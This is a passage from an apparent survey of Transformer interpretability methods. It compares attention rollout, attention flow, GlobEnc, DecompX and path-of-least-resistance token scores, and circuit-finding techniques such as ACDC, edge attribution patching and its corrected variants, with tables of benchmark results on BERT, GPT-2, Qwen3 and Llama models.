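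They fine-tuned BERT on film reviews (SST-2), pairs of sentences that may contradict each other (MNLI) and hate speech (HateXplain). For each example, they compared the token scores with those from gradient × input, taking the length of the product vector as each token's score. The table gives the rank correlations between the two sets of scores after rollout has multiplied the layers' matrices together.

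| What the layer tables contain | SST-2 | MNLI | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights, half-and-half rule | −0.24 | −0.05 | 0.13 |
| Attention weights, measured residual share | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.53 |
| Vector lengths, half-and-half rule | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Vector lengths with first residual connection | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| The same, plus first normalisation | −0.21 | −0.06 | 0.08 |
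| Both residual connections and normalisations (GlobEnc) | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.72 |

In BERT, much of rollout's poor performance comes from the per-layer matrices it multiplies. Using vector lengths to build these matrices and measuring the residual connection's share both help a great deal.

However, including the first normalisation without the second removes nearly all of the gain. The learned scales of the two normalisations probably offset each other partly, so a table that includes only the first contains a distortion that the second would have removed.

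These correlations measure agreement with another attribution method, not with the results of interventions. Experiments by Ali and colleagues showed that gradients are unreliable at normalisation layers, so a score of 0.77 might partly reflect errors that both methods share.

### DecompX: carrying vectors between layers

Any table of single numbers discards the direction of each contribution. Suppose token A has contributed the same vector $v$ to two positions. In the next layer, one head copies $v$ from the first position to the answer position, while another reads the second position and writes $-0.9v$ to the answer position, which therefore receives only $0.1v$ from A. Rollout adds a positive number for each route, so A gets a high score. Better tables can't correct this, because the cancellation depends on how the next layer transforms the vector, which the table has already reduced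 to a number.

Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2023), in *DecompX*, therefore keep the vectors. At every layer they write the vector at position $i$ as a sum with one part for each input token $k$:

$$x_i = \sum_k x_{i \leftarrow k}$$

They then put all the parts through the layer. With the attention weights frozen, the part that attention adds at position $i$ from token $k$ is

$$z_{i \leftarrow k} = \sum_h \sum_j \alpha^h_{ij}\, x_{j \leftarrow k} W^h$$

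where $W^h$ combines the value and output matrices of head $h$. The sum over $j$ collects everything that token $k$ had already contributed to any position. The residual connection adds $x_{i \leftarrow k}$, and the normalisation divides every part by the scale from the observed run. After the last layer, the same procedure takes the parts at [CLS] through the classifier, which gives each token a positive or negative share of each logit. A word that argues against the predicted label gets a negative score, which neither GlobEnc nor ALTI can provide.

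For the feed-forward network, DecompX replaces each neuron's activation function with a straight line through the origin and the point given by the neuron's observed input and output. If a neuron's input is 2, made up of 3 from one token and −1 from another, the GELU function that BERT uses outputs about 1.95. The line has a slope of 0.977, so DecompX assigns 2.93 to the first token and −0.98 to the second, which add up to the output.

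As with the frozen normalisation scale, an exact split doesn't guarantee a correct prediction of what happens when an input is removed. If the inputs are 5 and −5.5, the neuron receives −0.5 and outputs −0.15. The slope is 0.31, so the first token gets credit for 1.54, but without the second token the neuron would output 5.

The method also needs a rule for dividing the biases among the tokens, because biases belong to no token but the shares must add up to the logits. DecompX divides each bias in proportion to the absolute value of the dot product between the bias and each token's part. Modarressi and colleagues chose this rule after preliminary tests and acknowledge that others are possible.

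They report that DecompX consistently did better in standard faithfulness tests than gradient-based methods, GlobEnc and ALTI. However, it needs much more memory than a table of shares. For a fourteen-token sentence in BERT-base, the table has 196 numbers per layer, while DecompX carries 196 vectors of 768 numbers each. Both DecompX and GlobEnc were designed for encoders, and people still use them there. *FrugalPrompt* (2025), for example, uses one or the other in a BERT-type model to score prompt tokens and decide which to keep when shortening a prompt for a large language model.

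### Is attention flow a Shapley value?

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021), in *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations*, argued that flow scores are Shapley values. A token's Shapley value is its average contribution to the result over every order in which the tokens could be added. Shapley values guarantee, for example, that a token that never changes the result gets zero and that two tokens with identical effects get the same score. Calculating them exactly normally takes a great deal of computation, so getting them from one flow calculation would be convenient.

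The claim holds only if all the tokens being scored belong to the same layer. The quantity divided among them must be the total flow, not the model's accuracy or the probability of its answer. The flow must also be computed only once, for the whole graph, with each group of tokens credited with whatever flowed through its members in that solution. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky argue that, under these conditions, blocking one token lowers the total by exactly the flow that had passed through it. They also conclude that neither attention weights nor rollout can be Shapley values.

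Metzger, Siber and colleagues (2022), in *Attention Flows for General Transformers*, found a counterexample in which maximum flow need not match the Shapley values. Tokens A and B can each send 0.5 to a third node, but only 0.5 in total can leave that node. Either token could fill that capacity alone, so what A adds depends on whether B is already included. The two tokens are interchangeable, so their Shapley values should be 0.25 each, but a maximum-flow algorithm may send all 0.5 through A and none through B.

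The example also has infinitely many maximum flows, because the 0.5 can be divided between A and B in any way. Azarkhalili and Libbrecht (2025), in *Generalized Attention Flow*, showed that this problem is common in practice. They set up the same flow problem twice, reversing the edges the second time, and got different token scores for every sentence they tried. Shapley values are unique for a given game, so scores that depend on the direction of the calculation can't be Shapley values.

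Metzger and colleagues avoid the competition by calculating a separate maximum flow for each token and defining a group's flow as the sum of its members' flows. A and B then get 0.5 each, and their total of 1 is twice what the network could carry. Azarkhalili and Libbrecht keep the joint calculation but add a penalty that grows without limit as the flow through any edge approaches zero or the edge's capacity. The penalty makes the best solution unique and, in the example, splits the flow evenly.

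Both approaches produce Shapley values, but for a reason that has little to do with Transformers. Any fixed scores are Shapley values if a group's result is defined as the sum of its members' scores, because each token then adds the same amount regardless of the order in which tokens join the group. Metzger and colleagues call their own result trivial. The guarantees concern how the method divides the flow and give no reason to think that the amount of flow matches a token's effect on the prediction.

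### Weighting the capacities by gradients

Azarkhalili and Libbrecht tested their scores against the model. They tried two kinds of capacities: attention weights, and values from the rule Chefer and colleagues used in 2021, which multiplies each weight by its gradient and drops negative products.

They used BERT classifiers for film, restaurant and product reviews and for news topics. For each text, they masked between 10 and 90 per cent of the tokens, starting with the highest scores, and averaged the fall in the probability of the predicted class, where a larger fall is better.

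| Method | SST-2 | IMDB | Yelp | Amazon | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.348 | 0.329 | 0.383 | 0.353 | 0.301 |
| Rollout | 0.322 | 0.354 | 0.260 | 0.304 | 0.249 |
| Flow, attention weights | 0.371 | 0.313 | 0.398 | 0.388 | 0.352 |
| Relevance × gradients, multiplied across layers | 0.399 | 0.355 | 0.411 | 0.375 | 0.377 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.401 | 0.350 | 0.409 | 0.434 | 0.393 |
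| Flow, attention weights × gradients | 0.427 | 0.498 | 0.429 | 0.439 | 0.398 |

Flow based on attention weights beats rollout on four of the five datasets, but integrated gradients, which doesn't use the attention graph, beats both on almost all of them. Adding gradients improves the flow scores on every dataset, by far the most on the long reviews in IMDB. On Amazon and AG News, flow with gradients beats integrated gradients by only 0.005. On Yelp, a method based on layer-wise relevance propagation does best, with 0.443. Azarkhalili and Libbrecht suggest that slang and typing errors in the Yelp reviews hurt their method, but they didn't test this.

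The fourth row comes from Chefer and colleagues' 2020 method, which also uses gradients but multiplies the tables across layers. The flow version beats it on all five datasets, which is some evidence that flow contributes to the improvement. But the two methods also put different numbers in their tables, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of flow. The benchmark doesn't include a direct comparison, which would multiply the flow version's attention-gradient products across layers.

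Azarkhalili and Libbrecht's method took 2.3 seconds to score a single ten-word sentence, compared with 0.15 seconds for rollout and 2.7 for integrated gradients. They warn that the time increases with the number of tokens. Their software works only with encoders, so these results don't cover models that generate text.

### Why early tokens win in decoders

*Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) points out that information moves asymmetrically in a decoder, because no position can attend to later ones. Content from the first token can reach the answer through every position in between, whereas content from the last token can only move up through the layers at its own position.

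Counting the routes shows how strong this asymmetry is. A route from position $s$ to the answer at position $t$ has to move forward $t - s$ places in total, divided in any way among the $L$ layers. The number of routes is therefore

$$N(s,t) = \binom{t-s+L-1}{L-1}$$

In the sentence about Mary and John, GPT-2 small has 12 routes to the final "to" from "drink", the token just before it. It has 1,365 routes from the second "John", 1,352,078 from "Mary" and 2,496,144 from "When". A model with 28 layers has about 3 × 10²⁷ routes to a token from one a hundred places back.

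Jin and colleagues calculated each score for the case where every edge has the same weight $c$, so that no token matters more than another. One of the scores is the inverse of effective resistance, an electrical measure in which current spreads over all routes at once.

| Score | Value when all edges have weight $c$ |
|---|---|
| Rollout | $c^L N(s,t)$ |
| Flow | $c\,(t-s+1)$ |
| Inverse of effective resistance | between $c\,(t-s+1)/L$ and $c\,(t-s+1)$ |
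| Least resistance | $c/L$ |

The result for flow follows from the $t-s+1$ edges that lead from the source token to positions from which the answer is still reachable. Content can move along each of these edges in the first layer, stay at that position and move to the answer in the last layer. These routes share no edges, so their capacities add. Least resistance is the only one of the four scores that doesn't favour early tokens, because every route has $L$ edges however many positions it spans.

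Real attention weights aren't equal, and each row sums to 1, so a large number of routes doesn't guarantee a large total. But the bias also appears with normalised rows. If the three-token decoder has twelve copies of its layer instead of two, the scores become:

| Method | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 0.939 | 0.059 | 0.002 |
| Flow | 1 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Least resistance | 0.058 | 0.056 | 0.050 |

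In every layer, tokens 2 and 3 take in some of token 1, while token 1 takes in nothing from them. Rollout therefore gives token 1 almost all the attribution, although token 3 attends to it with a weight of only 0.2. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (2026) cites a proof by Wu and colleagues that without residual connections, rollout in a decoder must collapse onto the first token as depth increases. Least resistance also ranks token 1 first here, because staying at a position that attends only to itself adds the least resistance, but the three scores are close together.

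The flow scores are running totals of the last layer's row for token 3: 0.6, then 0.6 + 0.3, then 0.6 + 0.3 + 0.1. A token's flow can enter the answer position only through last-layer edges from that token's position or later ones, so earlier tokens can use more edges. In a deep graph, the lower layers usually have enough capacity to fill all of these edges, so only the edges' total weight limits the flow. Jin and colleagues found that flow equalled this limit exactly in the instruction-tuned Qwen3-1.7B, a 28-layer model from Alibaba, so the last layer's attention weights alone would have given the same scores as all 28 layers.

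Depth makes the problem worse for rollout too. In two Qwen3 models, rollout over the first two layers favoured tokens close to the answer, with a correlation of 0.59 between score and closeness. Over all 28 layers, the correlation was −0.66, so rollout favoured distant tokens instead. Abnar and Zuidema could not have seen this in their own test because they used a shallow model in which all tokens could attend to one another.

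Early tokens may really be more influential on average. According to *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, a version of rollout that measures the residual share and averages over many texts closely matches the average influence of each position, as measured by gradients and by blanking out tokens. The match is much closer than for rollout without residual connections or with a fixed residual share. But a good average profile doesn't identify the important tokens in a particular text. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) objects more generally that rollout describes how a model routes information internally and doesn't measure a token's effect on the prediction.

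### Correcting for position

Metzger and colleagues tried to remove the bias from flow by dividing each flow by a number that depends on the token's position, so that every token gets the same score when all attention weights are equal. They describe the uncorrected bias as favouring later tokens, the opposite of what Jin and colleagues derived. When GPT-2 continued "My name is John, my profession is", the corrected flow shifted strongly towards "profession" as the model produced "doctor". The first token still had the highest score regardless of the text, both in GPT-2 and in DialoGPT, a related model trained on Reddit conversations. This may partly reflect the models themselves, since decoders often give the first token a lot of attention.

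Dividing the flow by $t-s+1$, as the equal-weight result suggests, would probably not fix the scores in deep models. Where flow equals the running total of the last row, all scores lie between 0.5 and 1, because the half-and-half rule gives the answer position at least 0.5 of itself. Dividing them by anything from 1 to several hundred would mostly rank tokens from latest to earliest. In the twelve-layer example, the corrected scores are 0.33, 0.45 and 0.6, which reverses the original order.

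*How Does Reasoning Flow?* (2026) addresses a different weakness. Much of the attention in a long chain of reasoning goes to filler words, formatting and abandoned ideas that never contribute to the answer. Its method, FlowTracer, gives more weight to edges that lead towards the answer and less to those that don't, so that what enters each intermediate token also leaves it. It then sends one unit of influence from the question to the answer and scores each token by how much passes through it. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) notes that reinforcement learning uses these scores to decide which tokens to reinforce most. The reweighting removes dead ends, but FlowTracer still adds up all the remaining routes. With reweighting alone, a token can therefore still score highly because many routes pass through it.

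### Testing the path of least resistance

Jin and colleagues originally expected effective resistance to predict a token's influence. In exploratory tests on 384 prompts it failed, while the path of least resistance did well. They then fixed their code, sample sizes and criteria for success before collecting data on 576 new prompts, which makes it less likely that their chosen method just happened to fit one dataset.

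They used three Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters and Llama 3.2 3B. Most prompts contained made-up records such as "river: M", surrounded by unrelated prose, and the model had to return one of the values. In the two-hop version, the model had to look up a word and then use that word to find the letter. In the first-value version, each key appeared twice and the model had to return the earlier value. The other 128 prompts were questions about Wikipedia passages from SQuAD, a reading comprehension dataset, and each had a one-word answer.

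In each prompt, they replaced twelve tokens one at a time with random tokens of the same kind and measured how much the model's preference for the right answer changed. They did this twice with different replacements and averaged the size of the changes. The table gives the average rank correlation between these effects and each score. "Closeness" ranks tokens by how near they are to the answer.

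| Task | Prompts | Least resistance | Closeness | Rollout | Flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single lookup | 283 | 0.55 | −0.11 | 0.23 | 0.08 |
| Two-hop lookup | 34 | 0.68 | 0.50 | −0.03 | −0.50 |
| First value | 131 | 0.56 | 0.04 | 0.21 | −0.04 |
| Wikipedia questions | 128 | 0.68 | −0.15 | 0.32 | 0.14 |

Across nine combinations of model and prompt type, least resistance had correlations of 0.52 to 0.68, higher than those of closeness, rollout and flow in every case. No method could have reached 1, because the effects are noisy. The effects of two different replacements of the same token correlated at only 0.59 to 0.71. Least resistance predicted the effect of a single replacement 77 to 96 per cent as well as another replacement did.

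Flow did badly because it barely depended on the content. In 383 of the 384 new prompts for Qwen3, it ranked the twelve tokens exactly from earliest to latest. The bias was weaker in Llama, where the correlations between flow and closeness to the end of the prompt were −0.67 to −0.55. The tokens' real effects were almost unrelated to position, so any score that follows position could not predict them well.

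On the Wikipedia questions, least resistance ranked the answer word first in 115 of the 128 prompts. Much of its success comes from finding the relevant words. For the made-up records, a score that only marked the tokens of the relevant records would have reached a correlation of 0.65 to 0.70, higher than least resistance did. Among the remaining tokens, where the effects are small and noisy, least resistance had a correlation of 0.19 to 0.33. The Wikipedia results are more impressive because least resistance reached 0.68 and 0.67, compared with 0.61 and 0.60 for marking the answer and question words.

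The route search may also matter less than one would expect from the name. In 94 to 100 per cent of the prompts, depending on the dataset, the best route from the answer word jumped straight to the final position in one layer and otherwise stayed on the residual connections. Each residual step has a resistance between 1 and 2, while a jump with an attention weight of 0.5 has a resistance of 4, and one with a weight of 0.01 has a resistance of 200. The score therefore depends mainly on how strongly the final position attends to the token in some layer. Using the highest such attention weight as the score trailed by 0.03 to 0.20, so it did nearly as well in some cases. Scoring a token by the narrowest edge of its widest route was about equally good in four of the nine datasets.

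Least resistance worked this well even though its tables were very crude: they averaged attention weights over heads and applied the half-and-half rule. Using the lengths of the value vectors made little difference on the made-up records and slightly worsened the results on Wikipedia. By contrast, most of GlobEnc's improvement in BERT came from better tables. Perhaps a strong direct connection stands out even in a crude table, whereas errors in small weights accumulate when a method adds up millions of routes.

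These results come from a recent preprint. The largest model had 4 billion parameters, the longest prompt had 307 tokens, and every answer was a single token. For Wikipedia, the researchers scored only questions that the model had answered correctly. They tested the original forms of rollout and flow, without corrections for position. They didn't include DecompX, so nobody has yet compared the best single route with a method that carries vectors through every layer.

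The tasks favour a method that looks for one strong connection, because the model could copy every answer from a place in the prompt. This method would suit a Name Mover's direct connection to "Mary" in the circuit for "Mary" and "John", but no route in the attention graph represents how the second "John" influences the Name Movers' queries.

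## Extracting a subgraph: information flow routes and edge patching

Scoring each input token doesn't show which heads and feed-forward layers contributed to a prediction. To find those, researchers extract a subgraph, a small set of connections that accounts for most of the prediction. They can score the connections in a single run and keep those with the highest scores, or replace what a connection carries and see whether the prediction changes. With either method, the residual stream creates a very large number of connections to search.

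### Why the component graph is so dense

Because the residual stream connects every component to all later ones, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, count 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small, the figure given earlier. A head in layer $l$ (counting from zero) can read from the embedding, $12l$ heads and $l$ feed-forward layers, which makes $1 + 13l$ sources. It reads them separately through its query, key and value. A feed-forward layer has $13(l+1)$ sources because it also reads the heads in its own layer, and the final output has 157. The total is

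$$\sum_{l=0}^{11} 12 \cdot 3\,(1 + 13l) \;+\; \sum_{l=0}^{11} 13(l+1) \;+\; 157 = 31{,}320 + 1{,}014 + 157 = 32{,}491$$

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, give 32,923 edges for the same model. The difference of 432 is three per head, so they presumably also count the links from each head's query, key and value to its output. The number of edges grows roughly with the square of the depth. A model with twice as many layers of the same kind would have 134,245.

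The model only keeps a running total, so it never computes these connections one by one. An edge is one term in the sum that a component takes as input, and most of the methods below change or score that term.

### Information flow routes

Ferrando and Voita's attention graph has two nodes per layer at each position, one for the stream after the attention block and one for the stream after the feed-forward layer. An attention edge from position $j$ to position $i$ has one sub-edge per head, which carries the vector $\alpha^h_{ij} f^h(x_j)$. The method freezes the attention weights and the normalisation scale. Residual edges carry the stream forward at the same position, and one further edge carries the feed-forward layer's output. The fourteen-token sentence about Mary and John has 105 pairs of positions, so the 144 heads of GPT-2 small give 15,120 sub-edges.

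Each node is the sum of the vectors on its incoming edges. Ferrando and Voita score each vector by its proximity to that sum, using the formula from ALTI. ALTI adds the heads' vectors before scoring them, but Ferrando and Voita score each head separately and add up the scores to get the edge's score. A head whose vector points against the sum scores zero.

The search runs backwards:

1. Start from the last position's stream vector after the final layer.
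2. Score its incoming edges and discard those below a threshold $\tau$, such as 0.04.
3. Repeat step 2 for every node that a remaining edge leads back to, until the search reaches the embeddings.

The method applies the threshold to each edge separately, so it avoids multiplying scores along a path, which causes problems for rollout. A chain of five edges that each score 0.05 passes a threshold of 0.04, although the product of the scores is only about 0.0000003. But the threshold can remove many small contributions that are important together. The search also traces contributions to the whole final vector, from which the model computes every logit, so it can't distinguish contributions that favour "Mary" from those that favour "John".

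Ferrando and Voita counted how often each head appeared in the routes for indirect object identification. The routes were mostly made up of heads from the known circuit, but several generic heads outside it also appeared nearly every time. Those generic heads disappeared when the researchers looked at the difference from prompts with three unrelated names. The Previous Token Heads mattered about equally on both kinds of prompt, so they don't seem specific to the task.

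They then studied prompts like "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17", which GPT-2 small has to complete with a later year. The original patching study contrasted these with prompts whose start year ended in "01". Ferrando and Voita found that the same heads were active on both, as one would expect, since the model still has to avoid "00" after "01". When the start year ended in "00", the heads known for comparing years became less important. Ferrando and Voita conclude that patching is fragile because its results depend on a template that a person chose.

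The choice of contrast matters, but their result doesn't show that "01" was a mistake. A head can be equally active for "41" and "01" and still write different vectors, so swapping those vectors can change the prediction. The "01" contrast changes which year the model compares against, while the "00" contrast largely removes the need to compare.

Because the method needs no contrast, it also works on ordinary text. In Llama 2 7B, Ferrando and Voita found that heads that attend to the previous token and heads that join the pieces of a split word were among the most important in their layers. Other heads mattered mainly for code, arithmetic or languages other than English. At the first full stop in a text, nearly all the information travelled along the residual connection rather than through attention or feed-forward blocks, except in the first and last few layers.

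### Replacing a single connection

Path patching changes a component's output for only one chosen receiver. Let $z_u$ be component $u$'s output on the original prompt and $z'_u$ its output on the contrast prompt. To patch the edge from $u$ to $v$, a researcher subtracts $z_u$ from the copy of the residual stream that $v$ reads and adds $z'_u$.

Patching the connection from S-Inhibition head 8.6 to the query of Name Mover 9.9 requires no linear approximation. The patch changes only the vector from which 9.9 computes its query at the final "to". The model normalises the changed vector, so the patch can also change the scale, and therefore the size of every other contribution to the query. The model then recomputes the head's attention scores, softmax and output, and everything that depends on that output.

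Wang and colleagues used this technique to find the circuit for "Mary" and "John", and *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) credits Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues with extending it to any number of paths. But testing every edge of GPT-2 small separately takes 32,491 runs for each prompt, and someone still has to decide which combinations to test.

### ACDC: removing edges one at a time

Conmy and colleagues automated the search with an algorithm called ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery). It starts with the full graph and works back from the output. At each component, it replaces the value on one incoming edge at a time with its value from the contrast prompt, runs the model, and measures how far the predicted probabilities have moved from the original ones, using the KL divergence, which is zero for identical predictions. If the replacement increases the divergence by less than a threshold, the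 edge keeps the contrast value for the rest of the search.

ACDC therefore tests each edge in a model that it has already partly altered. This can help when heads are redundant. If either of two heads is enough for a prediction, patching only one of them has no effect. ACDC would discard the first one it tests and then have to keep the other. But the resulting circuit contains only one of the two heads, and which one depends on the order of the tests.

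ACDC recalculates normalisation and attention each time it runs the model, so its errors don't come from linearising them. In one run on the task with "Mary" and "John", it found nine heads, all from the known circuit. In another, on the task with years, it found 68 edges, all from the known circuit for that task. That circuit has 262 edges, so ACDC recovered only about a quarter of it.

The results depend heavily on the settings. The table shows how well ACDC separated the edges of known circuits from the rest across many thresholds. A perfect separation scores 1, and guessing scores about 0.5. In the docstring task, a four-layer model without feed-forward layers completes the documentation of a Python function.

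| Task | KL divergence, contrast values | Task's own metric, contrast values | KL divergence, zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| Docstring | 0.982 | 0.972 | 0.906 |
| Later year | 0.853 | 0.461 | 0.701 |
| Mary and John | 0.869 | 0.589 | 0.539 |

When ACDC uses the task's own metric, a difference in logits or probabilities between right and wrong answers, it can improve this number by removing components that oppose the right answer. The resulting circuit may do the task better than the model. ACDC never found the negative heads that lower the logit of "Mary" when its metric was the logit difference. It did find them using KL divergence, but only at a very low threshold and along with many heads outside the known circuit.

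The known circuits are also imperfect standards. Wang and colleagues described connections between groups of heads, and Conmy and colleagues turned these into 1,041 edges by connecting every member of one group to every member of the next, so some of those edges may do nothing.

On 50 prompts about two people and a gift, information flow routes took 5 seconds, while ACDC took 8 minutes without separating queries, keys and values. Larger ACDC runs sometimes took hours, which makes the gap wider. The times aren't quite comparable, though, because information flow routes don't search the query and key connections.

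### Scoring every edge in one backward pass

Edge attribution patching, or EAP, estimates the result of patching each edge without performing the patches. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, built it on an approximation that Neel Nanda had proposed. If $L$ is the metric, the estimated effect of patching the edge from $u$ to $v$ is

$$\Delta L \approx (z'_u - z_u)^{\top}\, \nabla_v L$$

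where $\nabla_v L$ is the gradient of the metric with respect to the input of $v$, taken on the original prompt. One run on each prompt supplies all the differences $z'_u - z_u$. Since the input of $v$ is a sum, a small change has the same effect whichever term it comes from, and a single gradient serves every edge into $v$. One backward pass therefore covers all 32,491 edges. The residual sum creates the huge number of edges, but it also makes them cheap to score.

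The gradient passes through the normalisation scale and the softmax, so EAP doesn't freeze either of them. It assumes that both respond to a large replacement at the same rate as to a tiny one. In the earlier example with a stream of $(3, 4)$, the gradient estimated the effect of removing $(3, 0)$ as 0.543, but the true effect was 0.849.

The error is larger when attention is saturated. In the earlier example with two names, removing the S-Inhibition head's −3 from the score of "John" lowers the Name Mover's weight on "Mary" from 0.953 to 0.5. That is a fall of 0.453, but the gradient estimate is only 0.136.

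Syed and colleagues compared EAP with real patching on the docstring task and found a weak fit, with EAP's scores explaining 27 per cent of the variance in the patching results. The fitted line suggested that EAP overestimated the effects by about a factor of two. For the worst outliers, the effect levelled off as the value moved gradually from the original to the contrast, so extrapolating from the initial slope gave too large an estimate. Those edges all came from the embeddings, and Syed and colleagues suspect that a weighted average of two embeddings is an unusual input for the model.

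Even so, EAP separated the known circuits from the other edges better than ACDC did on two of three tasks. This separation depends more on the ranking of the edges than on the size of their effects. Running ACDC on the edges that EAP had kept further improved the match with the known circuit on the docstring task.

EAP fails completely with KL divergence as the metric. The divergence is at its minimum on the original prompt, so every gradient is zero.

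### Correcting the linear estimate

Hanna and colleagues replaced the single gradient with an average over several points between the two prompts. The resulting method, EAP-IG, borrows the idea from integrated gradients:

$$\Delta L \approx (z'_u - z_u)^{\top}\, \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_v L\Big(e' + \tfrac{k}{m}(e - e')\Big)$$

Here $e$ and $e'$ are the input embeddings of the original and contrast prompts, and the model runs on each blend of the two. Five steps are usually enough. In the attention example, if the score of "John" moved in a straight line between its two values, five steps would give an estimated fall of 0.390, much closer to the true 0.453 than the earlier 0.136. In a real model, blending the embeddings won't move the score in a straight line. The blends are also the kind of input Syed and colleagues considered unusual.

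To test a circuit, Hanna and colleagues ran GPT-2 small on the original prompts but gave every edge outside the circuit its value from the contrast prompt. They put the result on a scale where 1 matches the full model and 0 matches the model on the contrast prompt. The results varied greatly over six tasks:

- On "Mary" and "John", circuits based on real patching soon exceeded 0.8, while both gradient methods levelled off at about 0.6 with the logit difference as metric.
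- When the model had to name a capital's country, EAP-IG was at least 0.2 better than EAP at every circuit size.
- On subject-verb agreement, EAP's circuits didn't work at all until they had 1,000 edges. It had missed the crucial edge from the embeddings to the first feed-forward layer.
- When the model had to name a category, such as gems for diamonds, EAP-IG with KL divergence matched the full model at 2,000 edges. EAP was only halfway there.

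On the agreement task, EAP often selected edges out of a head but none into it. Such a head receives only contrast values, so the researchers removed it. When they selected 100 or 200 edges, these removals left the subgraph empty. Many heads lacked incoming edges whether the researchers used a greedy search or a simple threshold to select edges.

EAP-IG's scores correlated with real patching at above 0.8 on every task, and EAP's correlation was always lower. But EAP-IG didn't consistently estimate effect sizes better, nor did it rank all the edges better. Its advantage was mostly in the top 50 or so edges, which matter most for a small circuit.

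Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, looked for important components that attribution patching overlooks. They identified two causes and corrected for each. The first is saturated attention. When the patch changes a query or key, their method recomputes the softmax exactly and uses the gradient only from the attention weights onwards. In the example, the method would give the full fall of 0.453.

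The second cause is cancellation. Suppose a component raises a logit by 2 directly and lowers it by 1.5 through a later head. Patching shows a net effect of 0.5. If the gradient overestimates the reduction as 2, the estimated net effect is zero and the component disappears from the ranking. Kramár and colleagues repeat the backward pass with the gradient blocked at different layers, so that the two effects don't always cancel. They report that this clearly improves on attribution patching, which had already outperformed the other fast alternatives they tried. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) proposes a second-order correction to account for how the gradient changes.

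### Recent alternatives and comparisons

Jafari and colleagues introduced relevance patching (RelP) in 2025. It keeps the difference between the two runs but replaces the gradient with coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation. It can therefore treat the normalisation scale as fixed during the backward pass, which avoids one source of error in the gradient but ignores how the patch changes that scale.

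*Layer-wise Target Propagation* (LTP; Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) does not use a contrast prompt. It starts with the direction that raises the logit of the chosen token and passes it backwards through the model, with the normalisation scales frozen. This gives a new direction $t$ at each layer, and a component that writes $c$ there scores $c \cdot t$. In attention, LTP sends half of the signal through the values and a quarter each through the queries and keys, whereas UNPACK sends a third through each. For the softmax, LTP uses the rule from AttnLRP, so saturated heads remain a problem.

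They ranked the heads and neurons of Llama 3.1 8B. They then measured the probability of the right answer, as a percentage of its original value, both with only the top-ranked components present and with only those components removed. The table gives the first percentage minus the second, averaged over different numbers of top-ranked components. Known 1000 is a set of factual statements.

| Ranking method | Known 1000 | Mary and John |
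|---|---|---|
| Random | 7.8 | 5.7 |
| Information flow routes | 34.4 | 29.1 |
| Attribution patching | 81.4 | 84.4 |
| Size of attention outputs | 92.8 | 92.9 |
| LTP | 123.5 | 86.9 |

Simply ranking heads by the size of their outputs beat attribution patching on both tasks and LTP on one, which raises doubts about how hard the test is. A score above 100 is also not clearly a success. It means the selected components gave the right answer a higher probability than the whole model did, probably because the selection left out components that lower that probability. Hanna and colleagues' scale counts overshooting as an error, since the goal is to match the model. Setting the removed components to zero may also distort the results.

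A comparison with activation patching on 200 prompts about two people and a gift is more informative. Across the model's 1,024 heads, LTP's scores correlated at 0.80 with the patching results, and the two methods shared 14 of their top 20 heads. The rank correlation was only 0.39, but about 900 of the heads had almost no effect, so the ranking among them is mostly noise.

Jantsch and colleagues also varied how much of the signal went through the values and how much through the queries, keys and feed-forward gates. Sending 50 to 70 per cent through the values worked best for scoring tokens, while about 20 per cent worked best for ranking components. This supports the view that a method can find relevant words by following what heads copy, but needs the queries and keys to find the components that control the copying.

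Information flow routes did badly when Jantsch and colleagues used them to score tokens. On Known 1000, they scored −4.3, compared with 8.6 for random choices and 28.1 for LTP. But in the test by Chen and colleagues described earlier, they almost equalled UNPACK and beat AttnLRP. The two tests used different models and texts. Differences in how token scores were calculated may also explain part of the conflict, since a set of routes doesn't define one obvious score for each token.

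The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which Mueller and colleagues released in 2025, compares circuit finders on a common set of models and tasks. Attribution methods and methods that learn which edges to switch off both did well in its first results. Shared tests are needed because each study otherwise chooses its own prompts, replacement values and measure of success.

### What a route and a circuit are evidence for

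An information flow route shows which vectors made up the residual stream in one run. It includes components that contribute on every prompt, and self-repair can't distort it. A circuit found by patching shows which connections are enough to preserve the difference between two prompts, so it can leave out anything that works the same way on both, even if the model couldn't answer without it.

The two methods can find the same heads without finding the same mechanism. The S-Inhibition heads can appear in the route because they write to the residual stream at the final "to", and the route runs through that position along the residual connection. But their main effect is on the Name Movers' queries, and the graph used to extract the routes has no edge into those queries.

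Overlap between two circuits is also an unreliable guide to whether one will work on the other's task. Hanna and colleagues found an overlap of 0.58 between the components of the circuit for naming a capital's country and the circuit for naming a category. The category circuit reached 0.61 on the capitals task, but the capitals circuit reached only 0.2 on the category task. Whether a circuit works can depend on a few edges, such as the one from the embeddings to the first feed-forward layer, but an overlap score weights all edges equally.

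Even a circuit that matches the model may be incomplete. Many sets of edges can reach the same score, and a set that leaves out two components that counteract each other may score as well as one that includes both. Removing further parts from both the circuit and the model, as Wang and colleagues did, can expose such gaps, but there are far too many combinations to test them all. For a prompt with no natural contrast, a researcher can still extract a route and then patch the few connections that the explanation depends on.

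## Graphs of learned features: bypassing part of the residual stream

A circuit made of heads and feed-forward layers shows which parts of a model contributed to a prediction. But each part does many unrelated jobs, so we can know that a feed-forward layer mattered and still know little about what it computed. Single neurons aren't much better as nodes, because many respond to several unrelated concepts. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many neurons.

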